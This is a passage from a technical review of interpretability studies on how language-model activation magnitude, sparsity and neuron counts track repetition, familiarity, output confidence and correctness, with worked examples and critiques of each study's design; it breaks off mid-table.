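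A long run of identical tokens produces almost the same mark as that token alone at the start of a prompt. Each copy contributes the same vector v to the weighted sum, and the average of identical vectors is v. If five other tokens come before the run and every token receives equal weight, those five have half the weight after five repeats but only 1% after 495, when the result is nearly v. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of repeats grows, the model's final representation of the last repeat also approaches that of the token alone.

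In LLaMA-2, the norm of a repeated token's hidden state grew with the number of repeats until it was similar to that of the first token. Setting the responsible neurons to zero sharply reduced the norms of both the first token and the repeated tokens. Producing an attention sink took about 450 repeats in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3. For some tokens, including "Another" and "dust", repetition never produced a sink in LLaMA-2.

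A large norm is not a sign of confidence in this case. The first token of a prompt also has one, although nothing has been repeated and the model has almost no basis for predicting what follows. The large norm on repeated tokens doesn't help the model either. When asked to keep repeating a word, models with these false sinks often begin to write unrelated text. Yona and colleagues prevented this by holding one neuron's activity at its normal level. With this fix, three models' scores on five standard tests changed by about 1 percentage point or less, except for one fall of 1.8 points.

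Massive activations can also distort measurements of more ordinary repetition. If researchers average the norm over a whole prompt, the first token may contribute much of the total. The inverse participation ratio is even more sensitive to such outliers.

Attention sinks do not explain every failure on repeated words. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested five models that failed to count the items in lists of one repeated word. The models spread their attention over the list about as widely as they did in a similar task that did not cause the failure.

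### Neurons that strengthen during a loop

Language models sometimes fall into loops, writing the same phrase repeatedly. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models. For each neuron, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with that over the 30 tokens after. They called the neurons with the largest increases repetition neurons. In Gemma-2B, the four strongest became more active as the loop continued. The last layer had the most repetition neurons, with a smaller peak in the middle layers.

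Hiraoka and Inui selected neurons because their activity increased, so the result does not show that overall activity rises in a loop. Gemma-2B has 294,912 neurons, and many of the others may have become less active.

Repetition neurons help cause loops. Setting them to zero from the start of the repetition removed up to 25% of loops in new texts, or 35% with the best settings. Adding 1 to their activations made loops more common. The models finished the current sentence, then copied text from before the intervention. Strengthening randomly chosen neurons also produced many loops, though fewer, so general disruption probably explains part of the effect. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) similarly increased repetition by activating internal features linked to it. The effect was weaker in two larger models than in GPT-2 Small.

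Repetition neurons promote copying, while the main entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small makes the model less certain of the copy. Both become more active when text repeats, so adding their activity together would not show which effect was stronger.

### Identical loops with different confidence

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of producing the same loop in Pythia-1.4B. They gave the model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with the most likely token each time. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They kept the natural prompts that led to loops and, for each one, made a copying prompt containing only the looping phrase, written twice. Both prompts led the model to write the same phrase over and over.

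After natural text, the model assigned the phrase high probabilities from the earliest cycles. With the copying prompts, the probabilities started much lower and rose steeply around the second cycle. Confidence was high in both conditions by the later cycles.

The design probably explains some of the early difference. The researchers chose the natural prompts because the model's preferred continuation was a loop. In the copying prompts, the first copy of the phrase appeared without any introduction, so it is not surprising that the model predicted that copy poorly.

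The attention heads also behaved differently after natural text than with the copying prompts. Mahaut and Franzon translated each head's output into predictions and measured how far it favoured the next token of the loop over the most likely alternative. Two heads supported the loop in both conditions, but after natural text their support peaked only once the phrase had appeared twice. Another head supported the loop only after natural text, and another only with the copying prompts. With the copying prompts, some heads favoured tokens that would break the loop, and did so more strongly with each cycle. Mahaut and Franzon did not disable the heads, so these measurements don't show whether the loops depended on them.

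The loops also responded differently to randomness. Instead of always choosing the most likely token, the model sampled from the most likely tokens whose combined probability stayed within a chosen limit. In the copying condition, when the prompt already contained several cycles, the model usually repeated the same phrase even with a high limit. Natural prompts still often led to loops, but the repeated phrase changed more. One prompt about a film download normally led to a loop about a different film, but with a little randomness the model looped on the film named in the prompt.

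The differences between conditions were smaller in Pythia-70M. Pythia-6.9B gave broadly similar results to the 1.4B model, but the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision, which makes its results less certain.

These pairs of prompts would suit a test of activation magnitude, because the repeated tokens are identical but confidence differs in the early cycles. If magnitude depended only on the number of repeats, it would be the same in both conditions. However, Mahaut and Franzon measured which tokens the heads favoured, not the overall size of the activity.

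### More repeats, lower probability

Repeating a word many times can make a model less likely to predict it in a new sentence. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a word up to 30 times and measured its probability at two places. Directly after the repeated words, the probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off in the three models tested. In a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", it typically rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability was 0.223 after three copies but only 0.065 after 30. The average drop from each word's own peak was clear in all 13 models, although in one model the probability averaged across words was still rising at 30 copies.

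Only exact repetition produced the pattern. When Wang replaced the 30 copies with random words or with 30 copies of "table", the probability of the original word fell below 0.001. Replacing them with related words made synonyms of the original word more likely, but raised the probability of the word itself to only between 0.012 and 0.031.

For a subset of ten words, Wang also measured how much attention the models gave to the repeated words when predicting the end of the new sentence.

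| Model | Share of attention, 3 copies → 30 copies | Average probability of the word, peak → 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.11 → 0.47 | 0.125 → 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 → 0.29 | 0.134 → 0.106 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.03 → 0.24 | 0.058 → 0.042 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.09 → 0.14 | 0.400 → 0.260 |

In the first three models, attention to the repeated words grew several times larger while the probability of the word fell from its peak. In ModernBERT-large, which fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token, the probability fell similarly but attention changed little. A strong internal response to repetition therefore does not mean that the model predicts the word again.

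Output confidence concerns whichever answer the model prefers, so the probability of the repeated word is an imperfect measure of it. That probability may fall because the model has become more certain of another word. Wang's attention measurements are also correlational, so they do not show why the probability fell.

A repeated word is sometimes the wrong continuation. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary, the name that appears only once. Early in training, Pythia models favored the repeated name, and the 160M model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time. Later, the models learned to lower the repeated name's logit and chose correctly in nearly every case. The trained models could therefore be confident in a name that had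 appeared less often in the prompt than the other name.

### Fewer active neurons on repeats

None of these experiments tracked both overall activity and output confidence across repeats of a passage. Stolfo and colleagues measured confidence but tracked only selected neurons. Yona and colleagues measured the norm across repeats but not confidence.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports a measurement closer to those in brain experiments. It introduces a brain-inspired language model in which activations are never negative and only a small share of neurons is active at a time. In the second layer, 4.0% to 7.5% of neurons were active while the model memorised a random word, compared with about 2.5% while the word repeated. In a layer of 32,768 neurons, that would be a drop from roughly 1,300–2,500 active neurons to about 800.

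This drop in the share of active neurons resembles repetition suppression in brains, and it occurred with a random word rather than a familiar phrase. If all the active neurons responded equally strongly before and after the repetition, the norm would fall and the inverse participation ratio would rise, so the response would be both weaker and more concentrated. But the share of active neurons does not show how strongly each one responded, and the model's design differs from a standard transformer's.

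The result also fits both interpretations of the signal, because a repeated word is both familiar from the context and easy to predict. Random words that begin alike but end differently, such as Q X V M and Q X V K, could distinguish them. After another Q X V, fewer neurons should still be active if the signal tracks repetition, but more should be active if it tracks confidence, because the next letter is uncertain. The test would also need new words at the same positions in the prompt for comparison, since position alone might change the activity.

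## Active neurons, sparsity and certainty in language models

Many researchers study certainty without repeating inputs. They run a language model on ordinary text or exam questions and check whether some measure of its activity rises or falls with its certainty. They can test many more inputs this way, but they can't control how familiar each one is.

### An activation that falls as certainty rises

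*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) looked for activations that show when a model is reciting its training data. Slonski collected 100 passages that Pythia 1B had memorised, such as famous speeches, Bible verses and licences, and paired each with a similar passage that it had not. This gave 10,000 hand-labelled tokens, half of them memorised. A single neuron in layer 10 separated the memorised tokens from the rest with 99% accuracy.

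Another activation, entry 1668 of the hidden state, seemed to follow certainty more generally. It is unusually large from layer 4 onwards, but smaller when the model gives its top next token a high probability. At layer 13, its correlation with that probability was about −0.7, which means that a straight-line relationship between the two accounts for about half the variation in either.

The model is therefore less certain when this entry is more active, as with the main entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small. The reason could be similar, because a large entry also affects the final normalisation, but Slonski did not test this.

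Entry 1668 was low in memorised text, repeated text, the later parts of words and recalled facts, all of which Slonski treats as cases of certainty. A repeated passage need not have appeared in the training data, so the entry probably reflects more than familiarity from training. But all these kinds of text are familiar from either training or the context, so a signal of familiarity alone could produce the same grouping.

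The choice of passages adds to the problem. Slonski counted a passage as memorised only if the model predicted its words with very high confidence. The memorised group therefore excluded passages that appeared in the training data but remained hard to predict, which would have been the most useful for separating familiarity from confidence.

The grouping alone could produce the whole correlation. Suppose half of the tokens are memorised or repeated, and they differ from the other half by three standard deviations in both entry 1668 and the top probability. The overall correlation would then be about −0.7 even if the two quantities were unrelated within each half. A correlation calculated only from tokens that are neither memorised nor repeated would show whether the entry varies with certainty in other text.

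Some of Slonski's other results suggest better tests. A probe trained to detect memorised text sometimes gave high scores to passages that the model predicted badly. Slonski read 1,000 of these passages and found that 79% were mostly memorised but contained a few tokens with very high loss, often because websites reuse a template and change only a name. Just before the name, the text is familiar but the next token is uncertain, so entry 1668 should be large there if it tracks certainty and small if it tracks familiarity.

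In another test, Slonski put five memorised speeches before an unknown one and tracked the probe rather than entry 1668. The probe's score for the start of the unknown speech rose from 0 to 25 out of 100 in layer 15, although the model's predictions hardly changed. A signal of memorisation can therefore change without output confidence changing to match.

### Fewer neurons in correct answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, counted active neurons instead of following one activation. They had Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, answer each problem in the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, 64 times. For every token in an answer, they calculated how much each neuron had raised that token's logit:

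contribution = activation × effect of one unit of activation on the token's logit.

A neuron with an activation of 3 and an effect of 0.2 contributes 0.6. At each token, the researchers treated the roughly 500 neurons with the largest contributions as active. For a longer stretch of text, they counted each active neuron once, even if it was active at several tokens.

Because the number of active neurons per token is fixed, the total measures how much the set of active neurons changes. With 500 active neurons per token over a stretch of 32 tokens, the total is 500 if the same neurons stay active throughout. If each token after the first activates 100 neurons that were not active before, the total is 500 + 31 × 100 = 3,600.

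The total rose with entropy and fell with self-certainty, a score that measures how far the model's probabilities are from being evenly spread. Correct answers also involved fewer different neurons than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong answers contain more trial and error, and that each change of strategy brings in new neurons.

Wording could also affect the total, because a neuron is counted only for its effect on the token the model writes. An answer with a varied vocabulary would probably involve more neurons than one that repeats the same few symbols, even if the model were equally sure of both.

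A stronger test is to choose among several answers to the same question, which holds the question's familiarity and difficulty fixed. Chen and colleagues tried choosing the answer with the fewest active neurons, and also the answer whose active neurons agreed most with those of the other answers. They measured agreement as the number of neurons active in both answers divided by the number active in either. If two answers have 2,000 active neurons each and share 1,000 of them, their agreement is 1,000 / 3,000, or 0.33.

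The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 2024 and 2025 competitions, which have 60 problems in total. The agreement column uses the version of the method that compares each answer with its nearest neighbours.

| Model | Average of 64 answers | Fewest neurons | Most agreement | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74.6 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 75.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
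| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 51.7 | 61.7 | 55.0 | 66.7 |

Choosing the answer with the fewest active neurons beat the average for all three models, by the equivalent of about three to six problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gains were only 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

Agreement is less informative about certainty because it depends on the other 63 answers. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its answers, those wrong answers will show high agreement. Answers with similar wording also tend to involve the same neurons, so agreement between neurons may partly reflect agreement between the texts, which is also what a majority vote measures.

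On programming tasks, the answer with the fewest active neurons was worse than the average answer in seven of nine comparisons. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because programs can be right in many different ways and draw on a wider range of knowledge. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) found another limit to simple counts. Some neurons were more active when a model's reasoning led to a correct answer and others were less active, so these changes would cancel out if all the activity were added up.

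### More concentrated states on harder inputs

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, seem to report the opposite result. They found that activity became more concentrated as tasks got harder, which they call greater sparsity. They measured the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. Their main measure is

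top-k energy = sum of squares of the largest k% of entries / sum of squares of all entries.

A state with one entry of 3 and nine entries of 1 has a top-10% energy of 9/18, or 0.5, while a state with ten equal entries has a top-10% energy of 0.1. Like the inverse participation ratio, this measure does not change when every entry is multiplied by the same number.

The researchers made the tasks harder by using more difficult maths problems, adding wrong options to multiple-choice questions, supplying information that contradicted what the model had learned, and lengthening the background text. Energy rose in each case. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems with five levels of difficulty, the correlation between energy and level was above 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B. Energy also correlated with accuracy, at −0.915.

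These correlations describe groups of problems, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is noisy for individual inputs. Suppose the five difficulty levels are equally common and have average energies of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54, and individual problems at each level vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.05. The averages then correlate perfectly with difficulty, but the correlation for individual problems is only about 0.27.

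Results from DeepMath-103K, a larger collection with finer difficulty ratings, are similar to this example. The correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounted for about 2% and 7% of the variation in energy. The researchers report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the 7B model, but with 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a value. At layer 8 of the 1.5B model, the correlation was slightly negative. The energy of a single state is therefore a weak predictor of how hard a problem is, and the correlation depends on the layer.

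### Do the results conflict?

Chen's group found that uncertain or wrong answers involve more neurons, while Jin's group, which measured something different, found that harder questions produce more concentrated states.

| | Neuron count | Top-k energy |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Number of different neurons that contribute | Share of activity in the largest entries |
| Where | Neurons in every layer | Entries of the final hidden state |
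| When | Over a stretch of the answer | At the last token of the prompt |
| Harder or less certain cases | More neurons | More concentration |

Both results can be true of the same model. A hard question could produce a concentrated state at the end of the prompt, followed by an answer that switches between strategies and involves many neurons. The count cannot show whether activity at one token is concentrated, because it always includes about 500 neurons per token. Top-k energy at the end of the prompt is the same for all 64 answers, so it cannot rank them.

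A third measure is how much of a model's internal computation is needed to reproduce its predictions. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, using about 5,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles and ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each sequence, they built a partial network by adding operations, favouring those with the largest outputs, and compared its probabilities with the full model's. A computation is denser if the partial network needs more operations to come close to the full model's probabilities.

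Denser computation correlated with higher entropy in every model, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.37 and an average of 0.22. It also correlated with rarer predicted tokens. The frequency of the predicted token is different from the familiarity of the input, so this second result does not necessarily contradict the idea that unfamiliar inputs produce sparser activity.

The measure may also favour this result, because an uncertain prediction is harder to reproduce. Suppose a partial network puts all its probability on the full model's top token. It misplaces only 0.01 of the probability if the full model gives that token 0.99, but 0.9 if the full model spreads its probability equally over ten tokens. The more uncertain prediction therefore needs more operations to reproduce, even if the activity behind it is no less concentrated.

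These results do not support a general rule that familiar inputs produce sparser or denser activity. In the sharpening model of the brain, familiar stimuli evoke more concentrated responses. Park and colleagues likewise found fewer active units for familiar pictures in one of their image classifiers. Jin and colleagues, however, associate familiarity with more spread-out states.

### Why training might spread activity out

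Jin and colleagues propose that a model learns to spread activity over many entries for material it knows well, and that this process remains incomplete for unfamiliar material. To test this, they trained language models from scratch on artificial facts, each linking two invented entities. Rules connected the facts, so that, for example, if one relation linked A to B and another linked B to C, a third linked A to C.

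The researchers tested the models on facts from the training data and on two sets of new facts that followed from the rules. Only the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, showed a consistent pattern. The table gives that model's top-5% energy as a percentage.

| Training steps | Trained facts | New facts from longer rules | New facts from shorter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 30.28 | 30.54 | 30.84 |
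| 2,000 | 30.00 | 30.23 | 30.55 |
| 2,500 | 29.60 | 29.75 | 30.11 |

After 2,500 steps, the model's accuracy on the three sets was 81%, 63% and 38%. Harder facts had higher energy, but the largest difference was only about half a percentage point.

The experiment may also provide more evidence about confidence than the researchers suggest. The facts from shorter rules were the hardest because a question often had several valid answers, so even a model that knew the rules perfectly should have been unsure which to give. Energy rose at least as much from the easier new facts to the hardest ones as it did from the trained facts to the easier new ones. If the model had equal experience with both kinds of rule, uncertainty would explain the first rise better than unfamiliarity.

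Activity spread out on both familiar and unfamiliar facts. Between 1,500 and 2,500 steps, energy fell by 0.68 percentage points on the trained facts and by 0.73 on the hardest new ones, although accuracy on those new facts barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only well-learned material develops spread-out states.

Over a longer training run, energy on trained facts rose from about 27.5% to nearly 32% and then fell to 27.8%, while accuracy climbed from around 10% to 75%. By the end, the model's states were about as spread out as those of the untrained model, which had seen none of the facts. Researchers therefore cannot treat low energy as a sign of familiarity unless they also know how far training has progressed.

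A mathematical argument in the same paper tries to explain the rise and fall. It follows the average absolute activation, and in simplified form it uses the equation

rate of change = push from the loss − λ × average activation,

where λ is the strength of weight decay. If the average activation is 2 and λ is 0.1, weight decay shrinks it at a rate of 0.2. The average falls while the push from the loss is below 0.2 and grows when the push is stronger. The proof assumes that the push is weak early in training and becomes strong later, because of examples that the model still gets wrong.

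This does not explain the experiment, because the researchers trained their models without weight decay. Also, average activation measures size rather than concentration.

### Difficulty, length and prompt format

A hard maths problem usually requires more steps, is less similar to the training data, leaves the model less certain and leads to more mistakes. A signal that tracks any one of these will correlate with the others. Jin and colleagues could not measure how familiar the problems were to the commercial models they tested, because the training data are not public. They inferred familiarity from difficulty, so their results on those models cannot show whether familiarity or difficulty matters.

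Prompt length is another possible explanation. Jin and colleagues treat a longer background text as a form of difficulty, but it also adds tokens and changes their positions. Adding wrong options to a question lengthens the prompt too. Neither test can separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of length.

Two of their other comparisons are more helpful. Replacing a true statement with a false one of similar length raised average top-5% energy by about 0.06 in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, energy was 0.76 when a single random word came before a simple question, compared with 0.57 when a related sentence came first. The prompt with the random word had a more concentrated state even though it was shorter, so length cannot explain all the results. However, false statements and stray words may make a prompt both less familiar and more confusing.

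Longer answers have more chances to activate new neurons, so choosing the answer with the fewest active neurons might simply favour short answers. Chen and colleagues therefore compared answers after the same number of tokens and still found that correct answers activated fewer neurons. They also chose among answers after only 32 tokens and let the model finish the chosen one. This gave accuracies of 80.0%, 76.7% and 61.7% for the three models in the competition table, all above the averages.

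This is good evidence that length isn't the full explanation. But two answers of equal length can be at different stages, so after 1,000 tokens one may be checking a solution while the other is still trying approaches. The lower count in the first could reflect progress through the problem rather than certainty at each token.

The prompt's instructions can also affect how many neurons are active. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) compared prompts that encourage step-by-step reasoning with prompts that do not, in models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Fewer neurons were active with the step-by-step prompts, especially in the larger model. Researchers who compare familiar and unfamiliar questions therefore need to use the same prompt format for both.

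### What correlations can establish

A correlation can show that a signal is useful for prediction, even if nobody knows why. For example, picking answers by their neuron counts improved accuracy in mathematics. But a shared cause can make two quantities correlate even if they have no other connection. Suppose difficulty has a correlation of 0.7 with a signal and −0.6 with output confidence. If difficulty is the only link between the signal and confidence, their correlation will be 0.7 × −0.6 = −0.42.

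Researchers can correct for difficulty if they measure it, but a rough measure corrects for only part of it. Two problems at the same level on a five-level scale can still differ in difficulty and in how many similar problems the training data contained.

A signal may correlate strongly with a model's confidence but much more weakly with its correctness. Slonski's −0.7 is a correlation with output confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) instead looked for features that correlate with correctness in GPT-2, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into many simpler features. Only 307 of 24,576 features correlated significantly, and the strongest correlation was 0.24. The two results come from different models and layers, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

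Finally, the correlation of −0.7 does not show whether entry 1668 helps to set the model's confidence, responds to it, or changes with it for some other reason. Separating familiarity from confidence also requires inputs for which the two do not change together. The Bielik study varied familiarity directly by comparing known names with invented ones, but confidence may have changed as well. Jin and colleagues suggest measuring concentration when models give false answers, which would be most informative for questions about subjects the models know well.

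## Familiar names with wrong answers

Confident mistakes about familiar subjects, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, can show whether a signal tracks correctness.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for such mistakes in language models by splitting wrong answers into two groups. Some errors come from a learned association with the subject. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model may name Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. Others are closer to guesses. A model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may still give Portland as her birthplace.

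### Blocking attention to the name

The researchers had two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They checked the answers against Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then reran the sentences while blocking the models' attention to the person's name. If an answer depends on what a model has learned about that person, blocking the name should change the model's predictions considerably.

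They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ),

where pᵢ is the original probability of option i, qᵢ is its probability with the name blocked, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and about 0.69 if the two sets of predictions have no option in common.

Suppose there are ten possible answers, and the model gives each a probability of 0.10 when it cannot use the name. If it originally gave one answer 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the divergence is 0.38. If it originally gave one answer 0.28 and the others 0.08 each, the divergence is only 0.03.

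Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About one in six of LLaMA's errors and one in seven of Mistral's were associated. Because the threshold is an average, some correct answers also fall below it, and an unassociated error just below it may still depend heavily on the name.

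### Similar activity behind right and wrong answers

The researchers then measured the norm of the hidden state at the tokens of the person's name. In LLaMA, the average norm for associated errors was close to that for correct answers in every layer. For unassociated errors it was smaller in nearly all layers, and in layers 10 to 15 it fell to about 95% of the norm for correct answers.

A 5% gap between average norms may be of little use for judging a single answer. If the norms within each group had a standard deviation of 10%, the AUROC for telling the groups apart would be only about 0.64.

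The smaller norms resemble Kang and colleagues' result for unfamiliar images, and Cheang and colleagues tested a similar explanation. A layer's weights amplify some directions in its input more than others, so an input that lies mainly along those directions produces a larger output. The names in unassociated errors overlapped less with the strongly amplified directions than the names in associated errors did. This suggests the model had learned less about the people in unassociated errors during training.

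The popularity of the names fits this explanation. Cheang and colleagues used monthly views of a person's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how often the name appeared in the training data, and divided the people into three bands by page views.

| LLaMA-3-8B's answers | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

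Associated errors also resembled correct answers later in the computation. In both cases, attention in the middle layers carried a strong signal from the name to the last token of the sentence, where the model predicts the answer. The signal was weaker for unassociated errors.

This affected how much the hidden states at the last token differed between sentences. Cheang and colleagues compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the early layers, the average similarity within each group was about 0.9. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. When the model retrieves little about a person, the last token's hidden state apparently keeps more of what all the sentences have in common.

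Some of the resemblance follows from the method. The researchers sorted errors by the effect of blocking attention to the name, so associated errors were bound to depend on that attention. As a further check, they corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token. Each change had a similar effect on associated errors and correct answers. But they again measured the effect through the model's predictions, so the norms are more independent evidence.

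### Detecting the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues next tested whether common error detectors could separate correct answers from each kind of error. They trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. One probe used the hidden state at the last token, another the hidden states at the name, and a third the attention from the last token to the name. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

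| Signal | Correct vs. unassociated errors | Correct vs. associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Name probe | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well, including popularity, which contains no information about the model's activity. For associated errors, popularity and output confidence were no better than guessing. Results for Mistral were similar. The last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated errors, while the probability of the answer had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.46.

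The last-token probe's score of 0.69 on associated errors is better than guessing, so the activations contained some information that popularity and output confidence lacked, but not enough for a reliable detector. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged about a third of correct answers. For unassociated errors, the same threshold caught 87% and flagged fewer than 8% of correct answers.

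The score may also partly reflect the type of question. Suppose 70% of associated errors but only 40% of correct answers come from questions about spouses. A probe that detected only whether a question was about spouses would then have an AUROC of 0.65. Comparing right and wrong answers separately for each type of question would remove this possibility.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers sometimes train a model to decline questions that it would otherwise answer wrongly. Cheang and colleagues tested whether this works for both unassociated and associated errors. They trained one copy of LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, and another to refuse 1,000 that had led to associated errors. They also trained both copies to keep giving 1,000 correct answers. They then tested the copies on new questions of each kind.

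The copy trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused questions that had led to associated errors, the familiar mistakes, no more often (28%) than questions the original model had answered correctly (29.5%).

Training a copy of the model directly on associated errors hardly helped. The copy refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It apparently learned no common feature of associated errors that would let it recognise new ones.

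### Familiar errors are also confident

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true. Their results support this but do not show whether hidden states reflect familiarity or output confidence, because the two rise and fall together across the three groups.

| | Familiarity of the person | Output confidence | Correct? |
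|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Usually high | Usually high | Yes |
| Associated errors | Usually high | Usually high | No |
| Unassociated errors | Usually low | Usually low | No |

The larger norms for correct answers and associated errors could therefore reflect either familiarity or confidence.

The labelling method increases the overlap. In the example with ten possible answers, blocking the name produced a much larger divergence when the model was initially confident. A hesitant answer changes less even if it depends entirely on the name, so the method tends to put confident errors in the associated group and hesitant ones in the unassociated group.

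The unassociated errors about the most popular people could help show whether the norm tracks familiarity or confidence. These errors made up 34% of LLaMA's answers about those people, and probably include many where the model recognised the name but was unsure of the fact. The norm should be about as large for these errors as for correct answers about equally popular people if it tracks familiarity, and smaller if it tracks confidence. But Cheang and colleagues averaged the norms over all the errors of each kind, which mixes popular people with obscure ones.

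### Famous, obscure and invented names

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* by Grzegorz Brzezinka measures concentration rather than magnitude. The study covers four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked them about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. For people, the prompt was "Who is [name]?" in Polish, followed by an instruction to answer in one sentence.

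He recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. After capping the largest values, he measured how concentrated each layer's activity was, using the inverse participation ratio and the entropy of the neurons' shares of the activity. A neuron's share is its squared activation divided by the sum of all the squares. Lower entropy means more concentrated activity. For example, the entropy is 0 for activations of (2, 0, 0, 0) and 1.39 for (1, 1, 1, 1).

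The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model and category. It separated famous from obscure names about as well, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. The obscure names belong to real people and places, so the result doesn't depend on invented names looking strange.

According to Brzezinka, activity is more concentrated for famous names than for unfamiliar ones. This direction comes from his description, not the AUROCs, because he reported any AUROC below 0.5 as the same distance above it. For example, a layer with an AUROC of 0.1 would appear as 0.9, even though its pattern ran the opposite way.

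More concentrated activity for familiar names resembles the sharpening model of the brain, but it is the opposite of what Jin and colleagues proposed for language models, in which familiar material produces more spread-out states. However, Jin's group measured the final hidden state, while Brzezinka measured neurons within each layer and got his best results mostly in the middle and later layers.

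Choosing the best layer can make a weak signal look strong. With 42 names in each group, the AUROC of a useless measure varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best of several dozen layers may be much higher by luck. Brzezinka therefore shuffled the labels 10,000 times and chose the best combination of layer and measure each time. The shuffled results for athletes averaged about 0.65, and 5% of them exceeded roughly 0.70 to 0.72. The real results were far above this, and were still 0.93 to 0.97 when he chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half.

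Concentration also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82. A pure familiarity signal should give an AUROC near 0.5 if both groups are equally unfamiliar. The AUROCs may be higher because the models had seen some of the obscure names, or because the activity partly reflects the spelling of the invented ones.

Spelling is unlikely to explain most of the signal, based on a comparison with two of Google's Gemma-4 models. Brzezinka gave them the same Polish names and prompts. For cities and writers, concentration separated famous from invented names with AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00, much as in the Bielik models. For athletes and musicians, whose fame is more local to Poland, the AUROCs were only 0.66 to 0.87. Under the strictest grading, the smaller Gemma model gave correct answers for 3 of the 42 famous athletes and the larger one for 7. The signal was therefore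 weaker for names the models knew less about, although the spelling was the same.

The familiarity signal did not make the Bielik models cautious. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models refused twice and expressed doubt once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but the larger Gemma model, given the same instruction, refused on all five attempts for 24 of the invented athletes and 28 of the obscure ones, compared with 7 of the famous ones. A model can therefore have a strong internal signal that a name is unfamiliar without expressing doubt in its answers.

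### Right and wrong answers about famous athletes

Brzezinka compared right and wrong answers about the 42 famous athletes to find out whether concentration also tracks correctness. Each model answered five times per athlete, and another language model graded the answers. The grader allowed harmless omissions but not important invented facts, such as a title the athlete never won. In the table, a model is right about an athlete only if all five answers passed. The table gives the AUROC of the better concentration measure and of a probe.

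| Model | Famous vs. invented: concentration | Famous athletes right / wrong | Right vs. wrong: concentration | Right vs. wrong: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
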